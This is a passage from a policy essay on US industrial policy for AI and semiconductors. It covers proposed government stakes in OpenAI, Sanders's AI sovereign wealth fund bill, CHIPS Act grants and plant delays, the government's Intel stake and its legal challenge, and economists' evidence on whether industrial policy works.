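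OpenAI's offer was more specific. In early July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Chief executive Sam Altman wanted every leading American lab to contribute 5 percent too, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* in Tom's Hardware. The shares would go into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. No other lab had signed up. The Decoder described the talks as "conceptual" and said the plan might need an act of Congress.

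At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5 percent stake is worth about $42.6 billion. If the fund paid out a twentieth of that each year, every American would get roughly $6. The stake could matter more to OpenAI than to the public. Sebastian Mallaby, Patterson's co-host, suspects that Altman wanted to show investors, ahead of a stock market listing, that the government supported him and would bring him contracts. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models. Only days before, the government had asked the company to hold back GPT-5.6.

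Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes much further. Any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics would owe a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in stock. The company would issue new shares to pay it (Reason, 2026), so one with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, leaving its existing owners with half the company. The tax would also apply to later share issues, keeping the government's stake at half. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from AI within 90 days.

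A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The President would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders. Sanders wants it to use that power against mass layoffs, for example. He told reporters that the public must be able to stop harmful developments as well as share in the profits.

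The payments are the weakest part of the design. Sanders values the fund at $7 trillion and would pay out 5 percent a year, or about $1,000 for each American. But the fund couldn't sell its shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), so the money would have to come from company dividends. The fund would own half of the companies' shares, so they would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends for it to receive the $350 billion it needs. Sanders acknowledged that many of them aren't profitable. Selling shares would raise cash, as Avi-Yonah points out, but would gradually use up the public's stake.

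Sanders justifies the tax by arguing that companies trained AI on humanity's collective knowledge, often without permission or payment. DeHaven replies that Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil and minerals they already owned or controlled. Ilya Somin, a law professor and another Cato scholar, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that Sanders's reasoning could also justify confiscating a house or a car, because nearly everything people make draws on earlier knowledge. He would leave writers and artists to sue for damages if a company used their work illegally.

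Somin also argues that the plan is unconstitutional. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation, and he thinks seizing half a company's stock is plainly a taking, whatever Congress calls it. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a building owner give up a small part of the roof for cable equipment. He considers it important that Sanders wants control of the companies as well as revenue.

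The idea of a tax paid in stock comes from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they answer that taxes needn't be paid in cash. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to reseed the beds of the Chesapeake Bay. That case helps them, but oyster shells don't carry voting rights as stock can, so a court would still have to decide whether taking half the votes in a company is taxation. Somin considers Trump's approach of bargaining for shares less obviously unconstitutional. But it is less voluntary than it sounds, since the officials doing the bargaining control contracts, export licences and antitrust cases.

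By December 2026 Sanders's bill had not become law, and Roll Call had given it little chance in a Republican Congress. The administration doesn't appear to have agreed on a stake with OpenAI or any other leading lab. In September Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and renewed his call for a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A pause would probably lower the share prices that his fund's payments depend on, though that may not bother him if his main aim is control.

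None of these proposals fits the usual case for industrial policy. Investors have already given the leading labs enormous sums, and Mallaby doubts that the country would lose much if OpenAI disappeared, since the US has several other leading labs. The better argument for public ownership is that if AI shifts income from workers to shareholders, people who own no shares will fall behind. But Congress could address that by taxing profits or capital gains, without giving officials a vote on what chatbots may say. Avi-Yonah thinks control is the greater benefit of public ownership. He argues that AI matters at least as much to national security as quantum computing, in which the government has announced $2 billion of stakes, and he would give the government a golden share in the leading AI companies.

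### What AI companies have asked for

OpenAI's requests have changed a good deal since March 2025, when it answered the White House's call for comments on the AI Action Plan. At that point it mostly wanted favourable rules: relief from state AI laws, export policies that would spread American AI abroad, and the legal freedom to train models on copyrighted work. It also wanted faster construction of data centres and power lines, and more government use of AI. OpenAI warned that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American companies could not.

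That October, OpenAI asked the White House to extend the tax credit for chip plants to AI data centres, servers and grid equipment. In November its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government guarantee borrowing to build computing infrastructure. After critics attacked the idea online, she retreated to a vaguer statement about government "playing their part", as Wheeler (2025) recounts in *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*. Altman said the company had discussed federal loan guarantees for chip plants but hadn't pursued them for data centres. A guarantee leaves taxpayers with the loss if the borrower fails, even though it can look free in the budget.

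In April 2026 OpenAI published a paper on what it called industrial policy for the age of superintelligence. Its main proposal on wealth was a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the page that introduces the paper, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them. Most of what OpenAI calls industrial policy here would share the gains from AI, whereas NSCAI wanted the government to pay for capacity it thought the market wouldn't create.

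Anthropic's own submission in March 2025, by contrast, called for tighter controls on chip exports, government testing of models for security risks, and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that taxes on relevant companies or higher capital gains taxes could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. The company has also explored a "digital dividend", which would pay Americans from taxes on the AI sector, according to a Reuters report in The Financial Express. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has raised the idea of sovereign wealth funds with AI stakes. But a tax would differ from OpenAI's gift because Congress would set it for every company, while OpenAI could negotiate the terms of its gift.

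The requests from OpenAI and Anthropic would both help their own businesses. OpenAI would spend less on copyright licences, and Anthropic would face weaker competition from Chinese companies with fewer chips. That doesn't make either request wrong, but it is a good reason for the government to base its strategy on independent analysis.

### The progressive objection

Progressive critics see these requests as part of a pattern. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argues in *AI Nationalism(s)* (2024) and *Artificial Power* (2025) that companies use the race with China to present their own interests as the nation's. The government then offers them land, power, contracts and lighter rules, and asks for little public control in return. Anyone who proposes conditions can be accused of helping Beijing. In its warning about copyright, for example, OpenAI turned a dispute with American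 authors and publishers into a question of national survival.

The critique extends to programmes that sound egalitarian, such as the national pool of computing power that NSCAI had championed. In 2021 AI Now and another research group, Data & Society, argued that the government would probably rent the computers from the large cloud companies, so a programme meant to reduce dependence on those companies would pay them instead. Cato's writers also fear that public support will entrench the biggest companies. They conclude that the government should withdraw, while AI Now wants it to set tougher conditions and first ask whether the public needs the technology.

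The companies answer that the competition is real and that the public will share in its rewards. Altman told Sanders that he accepted some public ownership, but not 50 percent, according to Bearer-Friend and Polcz. Amodei expects fast growth to create the tax base for shared prosperity. These are serious answers to the complaint about money, but Sanders wants the public to have the power to refuse, and they don't provide it. Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI's offer on this point by accepting that a law should let the government block unsafe releases.

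China's progress in AI is real, even if lobbyists also use it to make their case. AI Now's argument doesn't refute that progress, but it does show that having a real rival can't by itself justify a particular subsidy. A company that wants public money for a data centre should still have to explain why private investors won't pay for it and what the public gets in return.

Progressives disagree about how to get more control. Bearer-Friend and Polcz want Congress to legislate public ownership, and they regard a voluntary deal between Trump and Altman as corruption, with companies handing over shares to stall regulation. They expect such a deal would give the public no votes and that a later administration could undo it. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Senator Bernie Sanders’ worry about a few billionaires deciding the future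 of AI but think there are better ways to prevent it than taking stock. Avi-Yonah suggests that the government may need to treat the largest AI companies as public utilities, as it did with railways and electricity companies a century ago. Regulators could then supervise their prices and services without owning shares.

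## What the record since 2021 shows

NSCAI gave China a reasonable chance of overtaking the US in AI by about 2031, which is still years away. So far the US has done better than the commission feared. In late 2026 American companies have the strongest models, and the best downloadable Chinese models trail them by some months. The US has kept its lead without a Technology Competitiveness Council and with a fraction of the research money NSCAI wanted.

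Private investors put $109 billion into American AI in 2024, about 33 times the government's non-defence spending on AI research in the following fiscal year. It was also nearly 12 times the private investment in Chinese AI by Stanford University's count, which excludes China's large state funds.

This is good evidence that American AI companies didn't need a national plan to raise money or build leading models, but weaker evidence that the US is safely ahead. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, only four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model. A lead of some months in 2026 could be lost by 2031.

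The government also carried out part of NSCAI's programme. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. Nobody knows how large the American lead would be without the controls, which may also have pushed Chinese engineers to do more with fewer chips. Commerce imposed the controls under powers it already had, so they are stronger evidence for having a chip policy than for creating a new council.

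Older public research also contributed to today's AI chips. In the 1990s, Energy Department laboratories helped develop the use of extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. A Dutch company, ASML, turned the technique into a product. American chip designers benefited from the research, but only after about two decades, and much of the manufacturing business went abroad.

Heavy investment in AI models has not removed NSCAI's biggest worry about chips, which was dependence on Taiwan. Taiwan still makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*. Nvidia designs its chips in the US but depends on TSMC to manufacture them. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore hurt American AI labs however good their models were.

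### How the CHIPS Act pays companies

The CHIPS Act supports chip plants through grants and a tax credit. Companies apply to the Commerce Department for grants, and officials negotiate each amount, typically 5 to 15 percent of the project's cost. They then pay in stages as the company reaches construction and production milestones. The credit leaves much less to officials' judgment. It originally returned 25 percent of the qualifying cost of any chip plant, in cash if the company owed too little tax to use it. In 2025 Congress raised the rate to 35 percent for plants that come into use from 2026, but kept a rule that construction must begin by the end of 2026.

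The credit can be worth more than the grant. On a plant with $20 billion of qualifying costs, a 10 percent grant is worth $2 billion and a 35 percent credit is worth $7 billion. Much of the subsidy therefore goes to any chipmaker that builds a plant, even though most of the argument about picking winners has been about the grants.

Even the grants under Biden followed published rules. Sandler, a research fellow at Harvard, contrasts them in *State Capitalism in America* with the second Trump administration's deals, because companies under Biden had to compete for support and then for customers. Large recipients also had to share unexpectedly high profits with the government. Sandler thinks officials wanted this rule mainly to get honest forecasts from companies, since one that exaggerated its need for a subsidy would risk having to give some of it back.

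### Which plants are making chips

In late 2024 the Commerce Department finalized its four largest awards: about $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for the memory-chip maker Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. Samsung's preliminary award had been $6.4 billion, but officials cut it after the company scaled back its plans in Texas.

| Plant | Early target | Later schedule or result |
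|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Phoenix, first plant | Production in 2024 | High-volume production since late 2024 |
| TSMC, Phoenix, second plant | Production in 2026 | Volume production due in the second half of 2027 |
| Intel, Arizona | Production in 2024 | Production began in late 2025 |
| Intel, Ohio | Production in 2025 | 2030 or 2031, under the schedule Intel gave in February 2025 |
| Samsung, Taylor, Texas | Production in late 2024 | Put back to 2026 |
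| Micron, Boise, Idaho | Production in 2025 | Put back to 2027 |
| Micron, Clay, New York | Construction from 2024 | Construction began in January 2026, with chips due around 2030 |

TSMC has done best. Its first Phoenix plant is supplying Apple with more than 100 million chips in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July the plant was also contributing to TSMC's profits. That eases the early worry that American costs would make the plant a permanent burden, though taxpayers paid part of the construction cost.

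A finished building can still be years from making chips. TSMC completed the structure of its second plant in 2025, but it has to install the equipment and get the line to produce usable chips consistently. Customers then have to test their own designs on it. The third plant should reach volume production by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth plant on 4 December 2026, but there is no public production date for it.

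AI processors also need advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon and fast memory into one part. TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. Until the US has enough packaging capacity, some chips made in Phoenix will have to go to Asia to be packaged, and the Arizona plants will offer only partial protection against a blockade.

TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona. The total includes $100 billion added in July 2026 for at least four more chip plants and packaging facilities, according to *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (James 2026). The government's $6.6 billion grant was about a tenth of the $65 billion TSMC had promised in 2024, but only 2.5 percent of the new total. TSMC made its later promises while demand for AI chips was soaring and Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips. The grant can't explain most of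 that later investment, though the tax credit may have helped.

The same problem affects the national figures. CSIS counts more than $450 billion of private investment in American chipmaking since the CHIPS Act passed, and cites this as an example of how government shareholdings can attract private money. But the federal government was offering grants and tax credits for the first three years of that period, and some of the projects predate the act, including TSMC's first Arizona plant, which was announced in 2020.

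Delays have been common, but the staged payments limited how much taxpayers could lose. Intel had received only $2.2 billion of its award by August 2025, so the government still held most of the money when the Ohio project fell behind.

### Childcare plans and the "everything bagel"

Some liberals blamed the government's own conditions for slowing the programme. Ezra Klein made this complaint in his April 2023 *New York Times* column, *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism*. Two months earlier, the Commerce Department had required companies seeking more than $150 million to submit a plan for their workers' childcare. It also asked about small and minority-owned suppliers, climate plans and share buybacks, and encouraged agreements with construction unions.

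Klein accepted many of these goals, but he argued that chip plants already cost much more to build in the US than in Asia, and that officials were adding requirements to a project that might fail at its main task. The title refers to the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, in which a bagel with everything on it collapses into a black hole. Klein and Derek Thompson extended the argument to housing, railways and clean energy in *Abundance* (2025), which gave this group of liberals its name.

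Gina Raimondo, who ran the programme as Biden's commerce secretary, answered that childcare was a way to get the plants built. The industry was short of workers, and she thought it would stay short unless companies recruited more women, many of whom couldn't take shift or construction jobs without childcare. The rules also let each company decide how to provide it. Her point about the shortage got some support in July 2023, when TSMC blamed a lack of skilled workers for a delay in Phoenix.

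Klein's complaint explains the slow grants better than the late factories. The big grants became final more than two years after Biden signed the CHIPS Act. Long application forms probably slowed them, but Commerce also had to build an office and bargain with companies that knew far more about their own costs. Childcare plans don't explain the longest plant delays. Samsung lacked customers for its Texas plant, and Intel was losing money and said it wanted to match its Ohio spending to demand.

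Environmental review better supports the abundance liberals' argument. Micron's New York project spent years under review before construction began. Congress exempted many CHIPS projects from federal review only in October 2024, more than two years after the act passed.

### The Intel stake

In August 2025 the Trump administration turned $8.9 billion in unpaid subsidies to Intel into a 9.9 percent stake in the company. According to Intel's announcement, $5.7 billion was the rest of its CHIPS grant and $3.2 billion was an award under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Pentagon. Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, which was below the market price.

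A court is now considering how freely Intel agreed. Earlier that month, Trump had called on its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes case documents reported by WIRED. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer told its finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's minutes recorded that the terms weren't attractive, but the directors approved a deal two days later.

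A shareholder is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board bargained and won the immediate release of the grants. A judge was due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

Intel's shares reached a record in June 2026, and Trump said the following month that the government had made $60 billion or $70 billion on its stake. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) traces the fall that followed. The most recent price below is from *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (International Business Times, 2026).

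| Date | Price per share | Value of 433.3 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, price in the deal | $20.47 | $8.9 billion |
| 22 June 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61 billion |
| 6 November 2026, close | $56.28 | $24 billion |
| 4 December 2026, midday | $59.70 | $26 billion |

At the December price, the government had a paper gain of about $17 billion. An ordinary grant would have brought in no shares, so in purely financial terms Trump's deal looks better than Biden's. But the table slightly overstates the government's position. About a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel meets milestones under the Pentagon programme, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*.

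Lincicome (2026), in *The Government’s Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, argues against judging the deal by the share price because the public gets no cash unless the government sells, and a sale could drive private investors away too. The price may also include a premium for political favour, he adds. In August Cato calculated that Intel would have been worth $268 billion less if its shares had kept pace with the chip industry over the previous year. Lincicome accepts that Tan's management explains some of the gap.

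The later fall doesn't show how much of the price was due to politics, because investors were probably selling AI shares in general. By early November, the chip companies Arm and Marvell had also lost more than half their value since June.

Intel's sales are also hard to interpret. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, visited the White House in August 2025 to ask for a tariff exemption, and officials reportedly pressed him to have Intel make Apple's chips. Apple got the exemption, and ten months later Trump announced a deal between the companies. Neither company had confirmed it when Lincicome wrote. If customers come to Intel to please the President, their orders are weak evidence that its factories have improved.

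Intel's output and its ability to win outside customers on merit would be better tests. Its business has recovered. Data-centre and AI revenue rose 78 percent in a year to $7.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*). Intel can't make enough server chips to meet demand, and new capacity won't arrive until late 2027. But the foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, was still losing money in the summer. Reported talks with Tesla could bring it a major customer, though neither company has confirmed them.

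To get the shares, the government also gave up its right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or take a share of high profits from the project. Those conditions tied public money to the construction of plants. As a shareholder, the government can profit even if Intel never makes a chip in Ohio, so the new terms serve the Treasury better than they serve the CHIPS Act's purpose.

The government's formal influence over Intel is small. It has no seat on the board and no special right to information, and it must vote with the directors on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share within five years, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business. That makes selling the factories expensive for Intel's other shareholders. The voting limits protect against officials running the company, but they don't stop officials from pressuring Intel's customers.

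### From one company to forty

By late October 2026, the government had taken or announced stakes in 40 companies, according to DeHaven at Cato. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 43 because it includes investments by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal bank that Congress set up to invest abroad (Ehsan 2026, *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*).

The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* counts pending deals, unused rights to buy shares and the golden share in U.S. Steel, so neither number shows how many companies the federal government holds ordinary shares in. No agency publishes an official list.

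The newest deals extend beyond chip factories. In October the Commerce Department signed preliminary agreements to give four companies $389 million in CHIPS Act research awards in exchange for non-voting stakes in each. Two of them, Helion and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, are trying to build fusion power plants. A more conventional deal will raise the government's stake in the chipmaker GlobalFoundries from about 3 to about 7 percent, while Japan finances two new plants in New York.

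The legal basis for many of these stakes is doubtful. The CHIPS Act doesn't expressly authorise the government to own shares, and Sandler argues that the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments had no explicit power to buy shares in listed companies. MP Materials, a rare-earth miner in which the Pentagon invested $400 million, warned investors that a court or Congress might find the agreement unauthorised or void. A defence bill pending in August would have given the Pentagon clear authority. Lincicome instead wanted Congress to require the government to sell its stakes.

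Oversight is also thin. Federal budget rules count a share purchase as spending and provide little means of recording returns. Roytburg found that, as a result, the rise and fall of Intel's share price appears in no budget document. When Congress created the bank rescue fund in 2008, it added a special inspector general and a congressional panel to oversee it. Nobody has a comparable job today. A coordinating council could take it on, but might be reluctant to report failures among companies it had chosen.

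### What economists have found

Economists have long struggled to tell whether industrial policy works, because governments don't choose industries at random. Subsidies that go mostly to declining industries will seem to cause decline, and subsidies for industries that were about to grow anyway will look more effective than they are. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (2023), by Réka Juhász, Nathan Lane and Dani Rodrik, reviews newer studies that try to get around this problem, often by comparing supported industries with similar ones that got no help. It finds that their results are generally more favourable to industrial policy than those of older studies, but depend heavily on the policy and the place.

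The review weakens the claim that governments always fail at industrial policy, but it doesn't give an average success rate that could be applied to AI, because it covers very different policies and much of its evidence concerns manufacturing. A promising result from shipbuilding or steel is weak evidence of whether the Commerce Department can choose AI companies well.

Lane's own study, *Manufacturing Revolutions*, examines South Korea's drive to build heavy industry between 1973 and 1979. The government directed cheap loans and other help to industries such as steel, shipbuilding, machinery and electronics. Lane compared these with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the drive. The favoured industries grew faster and became stronger exporters, and some of the gains lasted after the policy ended. Industries that bought their products also benefited.

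Lane shows that the policy changed what South Korea made, but not that it was worth the total cost. Judging that would require knowing what the same loans could have done elsewhere. South Korea was also catching up, so its officials could see how Japanese steelmakers and shipbuilders had succeeded. The United States has no such example to follow for the AI of 2035. The comparison with South Korea fits chip plants better, because TSMC already runs successful ones, although American wages and building costs are far higher than South Korea's were.

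*Scoring 50 Years of US Industrial Policy, 1970–2020* (2021), by Gary Hufbauer and Euijin Jung for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, graded 18 cases on whether the industry became competitive, whether the policy saved or created jobs at a reasonable cost, and whether it advanced technology. Support for research and development did best, with top marks for DARPA and for Operation Warp Speed, which sped up Covid-19 vaccines. Import barriers usually did badly, and aid to single firms had mixed results.

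The grades depend on the two economists' judgment and choice of cases, and can't show what would have happened without each policy. DARPA may also be hard to copy, because it funds many risky projects and expects a lot of them to fail. Still, its record supports NSCAI's research budget more than it supports the purchase of Intel shares. Warp Speed is a useful case for chips because the government backed several vaccine makers at once and promised to buy doses, so it didn't have to know in advance which vaccine would work. Washington could similarly promise to buy American-made chips from any company that met its standards.
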